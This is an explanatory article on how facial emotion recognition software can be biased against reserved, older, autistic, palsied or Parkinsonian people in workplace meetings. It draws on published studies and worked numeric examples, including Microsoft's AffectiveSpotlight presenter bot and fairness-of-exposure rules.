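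Image quality could also contribute to a gap. If a webcam sets its exposure for a bright window, a dark-skinned face may lose more of the detail around the brows and mouth than a light-skinned one. The basketball portraits largely avoid this problem because professionals took them, but Khan and Stinson note that the lighting in web photographs varies so much that even judging a person's skin tone is difficult.

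### Can a resting face look angry to software?

An action unit is a movement, but a single photograph shows only a position. A permanently low brow can look like one the person has just lowered (action unit 4). A mouth that naturally turns down resembles action unit 15, part of the predicted sad face, and thin lips resemble the tightened lips of anger. Wrinkles between the brows can look like the crease of a scowl.

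*Structural resemblance to emotional expressions predicts evaluation of emotionally neutral faces* (Said, Sebe and Todorov, 2009) showed that software responds to such features. The researchers asked people to judge strangers' personalities from photographs of neutral faces, then ran the same photographs through a classifier trained to detect emotional expressions. According to the classifier, faces that people considered threatening tended to resemble anger, those that made a good impression tended to resemble happiness, and those that made a bad one tended to resemble disgust and fear.

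The faces were neutral, so the classifier was responding to facial features that resemble an expression. People seem to do the same and then treat the resemblance as a sign of character. A manager and the software may therefore both see an employee as hostile because of the shape of the employee's brow.

Age can have a similar effect, though a small one on average. Albohn and Adams (2020), in *Everyday Beliefs About Emotion Perceptually Derived From Neutral Facial Appearance*, ran FaceReader 6.1 on 878 neutral faces. On a valence scale from −1 to 1, younger faces averaged 0.000 and older ones −0.051. Age explained only about 2% of the variation, so many older people would score higher than many younger ones. In another of the paper's experiments, students imagined a video call and moved each face to a comfortable distance. They put older neutral faces further away than younger ones.

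*Automated facial coding software outperforms people in recognizing neutral faces as neutral* (Lewinski, 2015) reports results for FaceReader on 100 studio photographs of resting faces. The software's score for "neutral" averaged 0.90 out of 1, while only 59% of human judgements were "neutral". FaceReader had trained on the dataset that supplied 70 of the photographs, but it also did better than people on the other 30. So a good frontal photograph may give software enough information to recognise most resting faces. But some people's resting faces could still score much lower than the average, and the software would misread those people in every meeting.

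A small difference in facial shape can also change the label when the face moves. For example, suppose software has only two labels, neutral and anger, and scores two employees. At rest, both have a raw score of 2 for neutral, but the first has 0 for anger and the second has 1 because of a low brow. Softmax converts these scores into anger probabilities of 12% and 27%, so the software labels both employees neutral. Both then furrow their brows while reading a spreadsheet, which adds 1.5 to each anger score. The probabilities rise to 38% and 62%, so only the second employee's label changes to anger.

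Subtracting each person's resting probability only partly solves the problem. The first employee's probability rose by 26 points and the second's by 35, although they made the same movement. Subtracting the baseline from the raw scores would remove the difference in this example, but many products show only the final percentages. Some products allow for facial shape. *Deceit and facial expression in children* explains that users can calibrate FaceReader for a person whose face naturally looks sad or angry. The version in that study also had separate settings for children, East Asian faces and elderly people. Someone has to choose the right setting for each person, which is harder in a meeting of 12 people than in a laboratory.

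### How much do the remedies remove?

More varied training images raise accuracy but don't necessarily close the gaps between groups. Xu and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated and mirrored their training images and increased the contrast, which made the standard network about seven percentage points more accurate overall. They measured fairness by dividing the accuracy for the worst-off group by that for the best-off group, so 100% would mean equal accuracy. The figure for race barely moved, from 88.1% to 88.8%, and the figure for age fell from 77.7% to 75.8%.

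Those altered images showed the same people, so they added no older or Asian faces. Collecting equal numbers of faces from each group would help more, but Xu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that this does not guarantee equal results. If raters label the same smile differently on men and women, a model trained on equal numbers of each will still learn that difference.

Xu and colleagues' other approach was to remove information about race, gender and age from the network's internal description of the face. One part of the network predicts these attributes from the description. Training then adjusts the description until the predictions are no better than chance, while keeping what the network needs to recognise expressions. Combined with the altered training images, this raised the fairness figure for race to about 92% and for age to about 81%.

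The ratio for age improved mostly because accuracy for the youngest children, previously the highest of any age group, fell from 80.2% to 65.0%. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 points for people aged 70 and over, but by almost nine points for those aged 4 to 19. It also rose by 2.6 points for Asian faces. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) reports that a newer method was both more accurate and fairer on the same dataset.

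Correcting the labels worked well in Chen and Joo's test, at least for gender. They trained a network on ExpW and tested it on photographs from the Chicago database, where 36.3% of the men and 36.3% of the women were labelled happy. The network called 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy. They then changed some of the training labels at random until men and women with the same action units were equally likely to be labelled happy. After that, the figures were 36.6% for women and 36.0% for men. They also balanced the numbers of men and women in the corrected training data, which may explain part of the improvement.

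Changing labels at random makes some of them wrong, so Chen and Joo also developed a method that keeps the original labels. During training, it compares sets of three faces. Two have the same action units, regardless of gender, and the third has different ones. The method adds a penalty unless the network's descriptions of the first two are closer to each other than to the third by a set margin. The network therefore learns to produce similar descriptions for a man and a woman with the same smile, even if raters labeled them differently.

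In repeated runs, this reduced the average gap from 5.9 points to 0.6. With a smaller network and less training data, the gap fell from 7.9 points to 2.8. The best of the four other methods tested left gaps of 2.9 and 6.2 points in the same two setups.

These numbers compare how many men and women the network labeled happy, not how often the labels were right. A network could label the correct number of men happy and still be wrong about which ones. The researchers also removed the easiest faces from the test, so the original gap would probably be smaller on a more ordinary set of photographs.

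The method also depends on software that detects action units equally well in everyone. Chen and Joo checked this for men and women, but *Uncovering the Bias in Facial Expressions* (2020) points out that wrinkles and scars can change how an action unit looks. In BP4D, a widely used set of training data for action units, most samples come from white people and from women, according to *Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Mitigating Bias in Facial Expression* (2021). If the detector mistakes an older person's wrinkles for a lowered brow, correcting the labels with its output could narrow the gap between men and women while adding a new error for older staff.

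## Does it favour expressive people over reserved ones?

Software favours expressive people whenever it treats facial movement as a sign of interest or goodwill, even if it labels every face correctly. Suppose two employees, Ana and Ben, listen to the same presentation with equal interest. Ana smiles and raises her eyebrows, while Ben's face stays still. The software labels Ana "happy" and Ben "neutral", and human raters would agree with both labels. If the product then reports that Ben is bored, the mistake is inferring "bored" from "neutral".

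Mislabelling a face, such as reading a naturally low brow as "anger", is a different error. More varied training data can reduce this error, but it can't help Ben, whose label is already right. A more accurate detector would only record his stillness more reliably. How unfair the result is depends on how much people's facial movement varies for reasons other than interest.

### How much do people differ?

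Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller (2024), in *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, measured expressiveness in 1,315 people in the United States who talked in pairs on video calls. Software detected their facial action units during the first five minutes of each call. The researchers used these to calculate one score that mostly reflects how much the face moves and another that reflects how varied the movements are.

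On average, the software detected a happy expression about 40% of the time, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Over five minutes, a person one standard deviation below average would look happy for about 49 seconds, and a person one standard deviation above average for more than three minutes. All other emotional expressions together took up about 10% of the time.

About half of the participants had more than one conversation, so the researchers could separate the effect of the person from the effect of the occasion. Differences between people accounted for 58% of the variation in the amount of movement and 32% of the variation in its variety. The conversation partner accounted for less than 1% of the variation in either measure.

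In a smaller experiment, 52 people each had a Zoom call with a researcher who posed as another participant. After some small talk, she proposed keeping 80% of a shared bonus for herself. Later the two chatted again, and the participant now had a financial reason to be likeable. People who were expressive in the small talk also tended to be expressive in the dispute (correlation 0.61) and in the later chat (0.82). Participants said they disapproved of the unfair offer, yet the software detected no significant change in how often they showed any of seven emotional expressions. With only 52 people, the experiment could have missed modest changes, but it suggests that facial expressions on a call may depend more on the person than on how the conversation is going.

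As with Sun's long office recordings, some of this consistency may come from facial shape or camera angle and not from expressiveness.

Suppose a product converts facial movement into an "engagement" score with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The variance is then 100, and 58% of that is 58, so people's usual scores have a standard deviation of about 7.6, the square root of 58. If Ben is one such standard deviation below average and Ana is one above, their usual scores are about 42 and 58. If real interest adds five points, Ben scores about 47 when a presentation fascinates him, which is still lower than Ana's 58 when it bores her.

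### Is a still face a sign of a cold person?

A manager might accept that Ben's face is weak evidence of his interest in one presentation but still take it as a sign of his personality. Psychologists have studied the link between facial expression and personality mainly through extraversion, the tendency to be outgoing and talkative.

Many studies measure expressiveness with a questionnaire. Gross and John developed one of the best known, the Berkeley Expressivity Questionnaire, in *Facets of Emotional Expressivity* (1995). It covers how strongly people feel the urge to express emotion and, separately, how much they show negative and positive emotions. People answer its 16 items on a seven-point scale (Chinese University of Hong Kong summary, *Berkeley Expressivity Questionnaire*).

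*Emotional Expressiveness, Extraversion, and Neuroticism* (Riggio and Riggio, 2002) combined results from 27 studies with 4,014 participants. The link between expressiveness and extraversion depended heavily on how the researchers measured expressiveness. The last column of the table is the square of the correlation.

| How researchers measured expressiveness | Results combined | Correlation with extraversion | Variation in common |
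|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 13 | 0.39 | 15% |
| Posed expressions | 8 | 0.22 | 5% |
| Spontaneous expressions | 13 | 0.18 | 3% |

The questionnaire figure may be higher partly because people rated their own personality and expressiveness, so those who like to think of themselves as lively could score high on both. Questionnaires also cover gestures and other behaviour besides the face. Gross and John's own study, the largest in the set with 1,392 people, found a correlation of only 0.21.

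A camera records spontaneous expressions, and the correlation between spontaneous expressiveness and extraversion is 0.18. If both traits follow a normal curve, a manager who guessed that everyone with a less expressive face than average was also less extraverted than average would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Smiling alone may be an even weaker clue. In one of the studies, of 46 people, it correlated at about 0.1 with extraversion on two personality tests, and neither result was statistically significant.

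The link was even weaker in the video calls. In Kavanagh and colleagues' large sample, extraversion explained 0.6% of the variation in the amount of facial movement and 1% of the variation in its variety. Agreeableness, the tendency to be kind and cooperative, explained 0.2% of the amount and virtually none of the variety, so a still face is very weak evidence that someone is unfriendly. The small experiment with 52 people had found a correlation of 0.31 between agreeableness and expressiveness, which probably exaggerated the link.

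Results for neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious and moody, conflict. Riggio and Riggio found that more neurotic people were slightly less expressive in behavioural tests, while Kavanagh and colleagues found that they moved their faces slightly more. The behavioural tests in the older studies mostly scored how accurately a face conveyed an emotion, so a face that moved a lot without conveying a clear emotion could count as expressive in Kavanagh and colleagues' study but not in the older ones.

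*More than a face*, a review of research on social anxiety, reports that socially anxious people tend to be less expressive, partly because they believe that showing emotion is bad. A socially anxious employee may be following a meeting closely while trying to show no emotion.

Women are more expressive than men on average. Kavanagh, Balabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous facial expressivity predicts real-world social network size and richness*, recorded 1,039 people across five studies. Gender and group size together explained about 5% of the variation in expressiveness, so many men were more expressive than many women. A score based on facial movement would give women a small advantage on average, but it would penalise reserved women as much as reserved men.

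### Display rules and culture

People also learn when to show their feelings. These norms, called display rules, may require a shop assistant to smile at a rude customer or a junior employee to hide irritation from a director. When employees follow them well, the expressions a camera records are a poor guide to what they feel.

The classic evidence is an experiment by Wallace Friesen, Ekman's collaborator. American and Japanese participants watched unpleasant films, and the two groups showed similar expressions when they were alone but different ones when a scientist was in the room. Researchers attributed the difference to a Japanese norm against showing negative emotion to someone of higher status. But Friesen did not ask the participants how they felt. The scientist's presence might have changed their feelings as well as their expressions, so the experiment can't show how much emotion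 the Japanese participants were hiding.

A meeting with a manager resembles the condition with the scientist in the room. If the manager's presence changes some employees' expressions more than others', scores from that meeting will partly measure deference to the manager.

Norms also differ within countries. Gross and John used display rules to predict which groups of Americans would describe themselves as more expressive. As they expected, women scored higher than men, Democrats scored higher than Republicans, and Asian Americans scored lower than other ethnic groups. These were self-reports, so some of the differences may reflect how people like to describe themselves.

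Culture also affects the people who label faces. When Ekman and other researchers asked observers in ten cultures to rate the intensity of the same expressions, observers from non-Asian cultures gave higher ratings. One group of raters might therefore see clear pleasure in a slight smile that another group considers almost neutral, and software trained on either group's labels would learn that group's standard.

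The recent video-call research doesn't establish how large these differences are at work. Most participants in Kavanagh and colleagues' 2024 study were American or European, and the researchers leave open whether people from other cultures would respond to expressive people in the same way. Even a well-measured average difference would not justify a separate software setting for each ethnic group, because an expressive Japanese employee and a reserved American one would both get the wrong correction.

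### Autistic people

A meta-analysis of 39 studies, cited in *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments*, found that autistic people show spontaneous expressions less often and for less time than non-autistic people. The studies had 1,358 participants, about half of them autistic. The average difference was 0.48 standard deviations, so if the scores follow a normal curve, the average autistic participant scored below about 68% of the comparison group.

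That figure combines several differences. Observers judged autistic people's expressions to be less accurate and lower in quality, but the expressions were no less intense and did not start later after a smell or a startling sensation. The gap was larger for spontaneous expressions than for requested ones. Many of the studies tested children, and the gap was smaller for people who were older or had higher IQs, so the figure may overstate the difference among employed adults.

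Autistic adults' expressions can also have a different form. Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, used motion capture to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults as they posed anger, happiness and sadness, both silently and while speaking a sentence. The researchers mapped every recording onto the same digital face, so that differences in facial shape would not count as differences in movement. They found the following patterns in the autistic group:

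- **Anger** involved the mouth more and the eyebrows less.
- **Happiness** produced a smaller smile that did not reach the eyes.
- **Sadness** involved raising the upper lip more.

Software trained on typical expressions might therefore miss an autistic colleague's anger, underrate their smile and label their sadness "disgust", since a raised upper lip is Ekman's predicted sign of disgust. Keating and colleagues did not run emotion software on the recordings, so this is a prediction. The expressions were also posed and may differ from those in a real meeting.

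Autism may not be the main cause of a still face, even in autistic people. Many also have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. By one estimate, about 50% of autistic people have severe alexithymia, while about 13% of the general population have alexithymia. Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham (2016), in *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder, may be related to the production*, showed emotional videos to children with and without autism and measured their facial expressions with software. Children with more alexithymic traits produced fewer expressions, while autistic traits made no significant difference. *New Technologies as Promising Tools* reports that the two groups differed only in their scores for "neutral". Each group had only 17 children, so the study could easily have missed other differences.

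In some studies, people with alexithymia have normal or even stronger physical reactions to emotional events, although the results are mixed. If so, their faces can be still while their bodies react. Alexithymia also makes self-reports a less reliable check on the software.

These studies use software to describe autistic expressions. For example, in *Identifying and describing subtypes of spontaneous empathic facial expression production*, Quinde-Zlibut, Munshi and colleagues (2022) used automated facial coding to look for different profiles of expressiveness among autistic adults. None of this research measures how often a product calls an interested autistic employee bored, which an employer would need to know.

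### Facial palsy and Parkinson's disease

Facial palsy is a weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles, often on one side. *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis* reports that 20–30% of patients do not fully recover. They are left with synkinesis, in which an intended movement triggers an unintended one. For example, smiling may also close an eye.

*Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* reports a direct test of software on people with facial palsy. Xu and colleagues collected pictures of 45 patients showing expressions of six emotions. Before training on such faces, their system recognised 24% of the expressions, not much better than the 17% expected from guessing. After training, it recognised 67%. Accuracy was 72% for patients with mild palsy, 66% for moderate and 62% for severe.

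The improvement shows that much of the error came from a lack of suitable training data. But the remaining gap grew with the severity of the palsy, and some of it may be impossible to remove, because the software has nothing to detect when a muscle doesn't move.

Errors can also begin before the software assigns an emotion. In a 2025 treatment study, *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, researchers had to correct by hand some of the landmarks a program placed on patients' faces, which nobody does during a video meeting.

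Parkinson's disease can reduce facial movement in general, a symptom called hypomimia or "masked face". It ranges from less frequent blinking to a fixed expression, according to the review *The Story behind the Mask*. The review quotes the neurologist William Gowers, who knew the cause but still saw anxiety in this movement symptom, describing patients' faces as "anxious and fixed, unchanged by any play of emotion".

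The symptom often appears early. In *Automated video-based assessment of facial bradykinesia in de-novo Parkinson’s disease*, clinicians saw reduced expression in 45% of newly diagnosed patients. *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia* (2026) reports that reduced expression can precede diagnosis by up to ten years in people with a particular sleep disorder. An employee's face may therefore become less expressive years before anyone knows why. Observers often mistake the symptom for depression, but *Automated Computer Vision Assessment of Hypomimia in Parkinson Disease* points out that patients who are not depressed have it too.

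Researchers have often applied face software to Parkinson's disease, mostly to detect it. The study of newly diagnosed patients used videos of people talking freely and distinguished patients from healthy people with 78% accuracy. *Computerized analysis of hypomimia and hypokinetic dysarthria for improved diagnosis* lists similar projects, most of them with fewer than 60 patients. These projects show that software can detect the reduced movement. They don't measure how often an emotion product calls a contented patient sad or bored, but a product that equates movement with engagement would give these patients low scores because it detects their reduced movement accurately.

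### Don't managers make the same mistake?

People also tend to prefer lively faces, so a vendor could argue that software would be no worse than the managers it assists. In Kavanagh and colleagues' experiment with 52 people, 176 raters watched silent clips of the calls. The more often a participant looked happy, the more the raters liked them, with a correlation of 0.75.

The preference is much weaker when people talk to one another. In the large video-call sample, each extra unit of movement, on a scale from about −2 to 4, raised the odds of a higher liking rating by about 17% after the researchers controlled for smiling and personality. In the 2026 study of 1,039 people, expressiveness explained less than 1% of the variation in liking.

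Balabanova, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Facially Expressive People are More Popular in Newly Formed Groups*, tested a situation closer to a meeting. They put 254 strangers into Zoom groups of three or four and asked them to rate one another after a five-minute chat. Participants liked expressive people slightly more. Expressiveness explained about 2% of the variation in liking and 4% in perceived warmth, but it had no significant link to how competent or trustworthy people seemed. An employer who used an expressiveness score to assess ability would therefore add a bias that these participants did not clearly show.

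Expressive people may also seem easier to understand than they are. In the experiment with 52 people, the raters used the silent clips to judge things such as whether a participant found a joke funny or disapproved of the unfair offer. The researchers then compared these judgements with the participant's own answers. Raters felt they could read expressive people better but were not significantly more accurate about them.

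Human bias seems more serious towards people whose faces move differently. *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis* reports that others see negative emotions in facial palsy patients even when the patients are smiling, and consider them less likeable and less trustworthy. Keating and Cook report in *Facial expression production and recognition in autism spectrum disorders* that non-autistic people have difficulty recognising autistic people's expressions. Autistic people also have difficulty recognising non-autistic people's expressions, which suggests a mismatch between the two groups and not simply a deficit in one.

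Software may be fairer than people on some tasks. In Lewinski's comparison using studio photographs, it recognised neutral faces far better than people did. One of his explanations is that people treat a smile as the normal state of a face, so a neutral face seems to lack something. But this advantage disappears if a product correctly reports "neutral" and then counts it as disengagement. In an older test described by Dupré and colleagues, people recognised subtle expressions far better than the CERT program did. Reserved people presumably show more of their feelings through such expressions.

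A proper comparison would give managers and software the same recordings and check both against what the people in them said about their own interest. It would report errors separately for reserved and expressive people, because overall accuracy can hide a difference between them. Suppose half of the interested employees are reserved and half are expressive. Suppose also that a manager wrongly labels 30% of the reserved group and 10% of the expressive group as bored, while the software wrongly labels 38% and 2%. Both misjudge 20% of interested employees overall, but the gap between the groups is 20 percentage points for the manager and 36 for the software. The test should also include bored people who smile politely, because software can also favour expressive employees by missing their boredom.

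The managers in such a test should include some who know the employees. A manager who has worked with Ben for three years may know that he frowns when he likes an idea, and can ask him if unsure. Software applies the same rule in every meeting, so if it misreads Ben, every manager who sees his score may get the same error. Ten managers judging him themselves might make different mistakes that partly cancel out. The software's error would be easier to measure and correct, though, because it is consistent.

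### What would calibration need?

The obvious correction is to compare each person's score with their own usual score. If the product subtracted Ben's usual 42 and Ana's usual 58, a five-point rise would mean the same for both. This requires a good estimate of each person's usual score.

A short recording is enough to measure how much a person moves in one call. In Kavanagh and colleagues' 2024 study, the amount of movement in the first five minutes correlated at 0.91 with the amount in the whole conversation. But one call poorly predicts a person's later calls. For people whose first and last calls were at least four months apart, scores from those two calls correlated at only 0.55 for the amount of movement and 0.36 for its variety.

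This doesn't necessarily mean that people changed over those months. If differences between people account for 58% and 32% of the variation, any two calls by the same person should correlate at about 0.58 and 0.32 anyway. The main problem is that a single call contains a lot of chance variation, and subtracting it adds that variation to the new score. Averaging several earlier calls reduces the problem. With a baseline of k calls, the variation left after subtraction is:

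share of variation within a person × (1 + 1/k)

The table applies this formula to the study's figures, assuming that each person's usual level stays the same and that calls vary independently around it. A figure of 100% means that subtracting the baseline removed nothing overall.

| Earlier calls in the baseline | Variation left: amount of movement | Variation left: variety of movement |
|---|---|---|
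| 1 | 84% | 136% |
| 3 | 56% | 91% |
| 5 | 51% | 82% |
| 10 | 46% | 75% |

With only one earlier call, the correction barely improves scores for the amount of movement and makes scores for variety more erratic. Five to ten calls give most of the possible benefit. They should cover different kinds of meeting, since a baseline from weekly budget reviews would not show what Ben looks like with friends from his own team.

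Subtracting a person's usual score corrects for their usual level but not for how far their face moves from it. Suppose Ana's score rises from 58 to 70 when she is interested, while Ben's rises from 42 to 45. Ana's change is still four times as large as Ben's. The product could divide each change by how much that person's scores usually vary. If Ana's typically vary by 8 points and Ben's by 2, both changes equal 1.5. But the scores of someone with a nearly motionless face may usually vary by only half a point, so a change in the lighting that moved the score by one point would look like a strong reaction.

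The product would also have to learn what each person's movements mean. If Ben moves his brow more than usual, he could be interested or annoyed. To train a model to tell the difference, the developer would need Ben to report his interest at many moments, in dull meetings as well as good ones. The developer would then have to test the model on later meetings that were not used for training. If it predicted his reports no better than chance, the product should show his interest as "unknown".

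Some people's usual level of expression also changes. If the product keeps an old baseline for someone who is developing Parkinson's disease, it will report a long decline in engagement. If it updates the baseline every month, it will hide that decline, but it will also hide a real loss of interest that develops just as slowly. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether a slow decline comes from the disease or from a loss of interest.

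## What happens when software chooses which faces a presenter sees?

When software shows a presenter the most reactive faces in the audience, the presenter feels closer to the listeners but may see fewer of them. The evidence comes mainly from AffectiveSpotlight, a research bot that Microsoft built for its Teams meeting software. The bot doesn't label anyone with an emotion, but it may leave a bored listener off the screen.

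For *AffectiveSpotlight*, Murali, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) first surveyed 175 employees at a large technology company, and 83% said they missed audience feedback when presenting online. Respondents most wanted to see confusion, engagement and nods, and were less interested in sadness or sleepiness. The researchers designed their bot around these preferences.

### How the bot picks a face

The bot joins a meeting as an extra participant, so it receives everyone's video. It then repeats these steps until the talk ends:

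1. In each frame, it estimates the probability of several reactions for every listener, including happiness, surprise, sadness, a neutral expression, a furrowed brow, a nod and a shake of the head.
2. It multiplies each probability by a weight and combines the results into one score. Nods and the furrowed brow, which stands for confusion, have weights above 0.5. Sadness and neutral have weights below 0.1.
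3. It adds up each listener's scores over 15 seconds.
4. For the next 15 seconds, it shows the presenter the listener with the highest total, in a large picture beside the slides. Nobody appears twice in a row, so if the same person wins again, the runner-up appears instead.

Suppose a furrowed brow has a weight of 0.6 and a neutral expression 0.05. Ben looks neutral for the whole 15 seconds and averages 0.05 per frame. Ana looks neutral for 12 seconds and furrows her brow for three, so she averages 0.16 (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6), more than three times Ben's score.

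Because of the delay in step 4, the presenter never sees the reaction that made the software spotlight a listener, only that listener's face afterwards. This works well for listeners who react all the time, but someone who frowns once, at a slide that confused them, may look calm by the time they appear.

The choice also depends on software that can misread faces. The bot's expression detector follows Barsoum and colleagues' design, as did the one in Microsoft's office study. Its confusion detector looks for action unit 4, the lowered brow, and reached an F1 score of 70% on a standard test set. A listener who is concentrating or has a naturally low brow could get points for confusion throughout a talk.

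### What did presenters gain?

Murali and colleagues tested the bot on 117 people from one technology company, in 14 groups of about eight. One person in each group gave three short talks on questions about COVID-19, such as whether to adopt outdoor dining. In one talk, the bot chose which listener's face to show the presenter. In another, the system showed a randomly chosen listener's face at the same large size. In the remaining talk, the presenter used the standard Teams screen, with the slides and a few listeners along the bottom. The order varied, and presenters did not know how the faces were chosen in either of the single-face versions.

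The ratings in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | AffectiveSpotlight | Random face | Standard screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of seeing non-verbal feedback | 5.87 | 4.71 | 5.00 |
| Presenter's awareness of own performance | 5.47 | 4.29 | 4.43 |
| Personal connection with the audience | 5.20 | 3.93 | 4.93 |
| Quality of the talk, according to presenters | 4.83 | 5.00 | 4.78 |
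| Quality of the talk, according to listeners | 4.18 | 3.92 | 4.38 |
| Length of the talk in seconds | 264 | 202 | 207 |

Presenters found feedback significantly easier to see with the bot than with a random face or the standard screen, and felt more aware of how they were doing. The bot and random-face displays looked the same, so the bot's advantage over random faces must come from its choice of person. The bot rated higher than the random face for personal connection, but not higher than the standard screen. Neither presenters nor listeners rated the quality of the talks significantly differently across the three displays.

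Presenters also spoke for about a minute longer with the bot. Murali and colleagues suggest that a responsive audience made presenters more willing to speak. The longer talks were closer to the requested length of around five minutes, but they were not necessarily better.

Presenters can feel aware of an audience without judging it correctly. The best evidence of their accuracy comes from comparing presenters' and listeners' ratings of the same talk. Presenters' ratings of satisfaction and engagement were significantly closer to the listeners' average with the bot than with either alternative, so presenters who used it seem to have learned something true about how the talk was going.

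That result comes from only 14 presenters, who were speaking to strangers. The listeners had muted their microphones and agreed not to interrupt through the chat, so their faces were almost the only feedback. In a normal meeting, a confused colleague can ask a question, so a tool that finds confused faces would add less. Microsoft Research's *Making remote and hybrid meetings work in the new future of work* (2021) acknowledges the small sample and calls for research in less controlled settings.

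### Who stayed off the screen?

The bot showed 40% of the listeners, while random selection showed 87%. In a group of about seven listeners, that is roughly three people compared with six. Random selection missed some people because the talks were short. A 202-second talk has room for about 13 windows of 15 seconds, and 13 random draws from seven people would show 87% of them on average (1 − (6/7)^13). The bot showed fewer people even though presenters spoke for longer with it, which gave it more windows to fill.

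One presenter worried that the system "could bias towards certain facial constructs and personality types". Another thought it might end up focusing on one or two people. These concerns are reasonable given what earlier studies found about resting faces and reserved people. But Murali and colleagues do not report the gender, race, age or expressiveness of the listeners who appeared, so we cannot tell from this trial whether the system was biased or which listeners it showed less often.

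After each talk, listeners answered questions about its content to show how attentive they had been. Comparing these answers with each listener's screen time could have better tested whether the bot favoured attentive people or just lively ones, but the paper does not report this comparison.

Showing the presenter a few faces can also change what the presenter does. One listener complained that "the presenter kept joking because one or two people found it funny". The listener would normally have spoken up to move things along, but the trial's rules prevented it. A presenter described acting "a little more silly" to see whether people laughed. If the software shows the people who laugh, the presenter sees laughter and tells more jokes, which gives the same people more to laugh at. Listeners who want to move on have no equivalent way to get the presenter's attention.

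### Does it help to leave off the label?

Murali and colleagues showed faces without emotion words, partly to limit the harm from mistakes. If software labelled an audience member "confused" when he was concentrating, the presenter might believe it, whereas a presenter who knows him and sees only his face can recognise his usual frown.

In *FaceValue*, Park, Tang and Chevalier (2026) contrast enlarging a face with displaying an estimate such as "a 55% probability of smiling", which they warn can make people too confident in the software. An enlarged face leaves the interpretation to the viewer, who also knows what has just happened in the meeting.

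The software uses expression scores to choose which faces to show, but hides the scores from the presenter. This protects people on the screen better than people off it. If the software spotlights a calm face by mistake, the presenter can see the error and ignore it, losing 15 seconds. But if it overlooks an interested listener, the presenter can't correct the mistake because that person's face isn't shown.

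Once presenters know how the bot picks faces, the spotlight works like a label. They may search a neutral face for confusion because they assume the software detected it. The trial could not test this because its presenters did not know how the bot worked. Several wanted to know how it picked people, and Murali and colleagues recommend telling users. That is right, but it would weaken this part of the safeguard.

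### How a small difference becomes a large one

Suppose seven listeners are equally interested in a talk. Each person's score varies from one window to the next, following a normal curve with the same standard deviation. Six have the same average score, and Ana's is one standard deviation higher because her face moves more. For now, the software can choose the same person any number of times in a row.

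Ana outscores any one of her colleagues in about 76% of windows. To win the spotlight, she has to outscore all six at once. The probability of this is:

P(Ana wins) = ∫ φ(x − 1) Φ(x)⁶ dx ≈ 0.41

Here φ(x − 1) is the density of Ana's score at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that one colleague scores below x. Ana gets about two in five windows, compared with an equal share of one in seven. Each colleague gets about 10%, less than a quarter of Ana's share.

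The table shows what happens under other rules.

| Rule | Ana's share | Each colleague's share |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 41% | 10% |
| Highest score wins, but nobody appears twice in a row | 31% | 11% |
| Half the windows go to a random person | 28% | 12% |
| Each person's usual score subtracted | 14% | 14% |
| Usual score subtracted, but Ana's scores vary 1.5 times as much | 22% | 13% |

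AffectiveSpotlight's limit on repeats reduces Ana's share to 31%, still more than twice an equal share. Two lively people could also alternate for a whole talk without breaking the rule. Giving half the windows to random people works slightly better in this example, and a presenter in the trial suggested adding some randomness.

Subtracting each person's usual score removes Ana's advantage if everyone's scores vary equally. But expressive people's scores may also vary more. If Ana's vary 1.5 times as much as her colleagues', she still gets 22% of the windows, because unusually high scores help a person get selected and unusually low ones don't count against them. Dividing the result by each person's typical variation would fix this, except for people whose faces barely move.

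The problem gets worse in larger audiences. With 50 listeners, Ana would win about 13% of the windows under the highest-score rule. That is more than six times an equal share of 2%, up from about three times. In a large audience, only a very high score can win, and a modestly higher average makes very high scores much more likely.

The trial's results were more lopsided than this example. A 264-second talk has about 17 15-second windows. If the windows were independent, the example's highest-score rule would show about 85% of the listeners at least once, but the real bot showed 40%. The listeners probably differed by more than one standard deviation, or the same people stayed lively for several windows. Some faces may also have been harder for the software to read. Adding up scores over 15 seconds gives lasting differences more weight, because brief movements partly cancel out and a permanently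 low brow adds points in every frame.

### What would a fair share be?

Search engines and recruitment sites have a similar problem, because they also decide whom people see. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define an item's exposure as:

Exposure(i) = Σ P(i appears in position j) × v(j)

The sum runs over all positions, and v(j) is the share of viewers who look at position j. A spotlight has one main position, so a listener's exposure is close to their share of the windows. Small pictures along the bottom of the screen would add a little exposure.

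Singh and Joachims give an example of six job applicants. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking them by score puts all the men first, which turns an average difference of 0.03 in relevance into a large difference in opportunity. Under a standard formula for how attention declines down a list, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, which is 45% lower. (Singh and Joachims call it 30% less, apparently referring to the gap in points.)

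The software could aim for equal exposure. *SealMates* (2024) describes a system with this aim for three-person video calls. It uses eye tracking to measure how long participants look at each person, and an animated character to redirect their attention. The ideal share of attention for each person is 1/N, where N is the number of people in the meeting.

Another approach is to give people exposure in proportion to merit. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, describes methods that give each item only the exposure it "deserves" based on its relevance. If Ana's score averages 60 and each of her six colleagues averages 50, her proportional share is 60/360, or 17%. With a standard deviation of 10, the same gap gave her 41% under the highest-score rule. The proportional rule therefore favors her much less, but her share depends on where the scale starts. If the averages were 30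 and 20, still 10 points apart, her share would be 20%.

Deciding what counts as merit in an audience is harder. A presenter may have good reason to look at the most confused listener, but the bot's score measures visible movement rather than confusion. Singh and Joachims assume that each item's true relevance is known, and warn that estimates of it may be biased. They note that the women's slightly lower scores could come from bias among 3% of employers. Ana's higher score could likewise come from her brow or her camera, and giving her exposure in proportion to that score would preserve the error.

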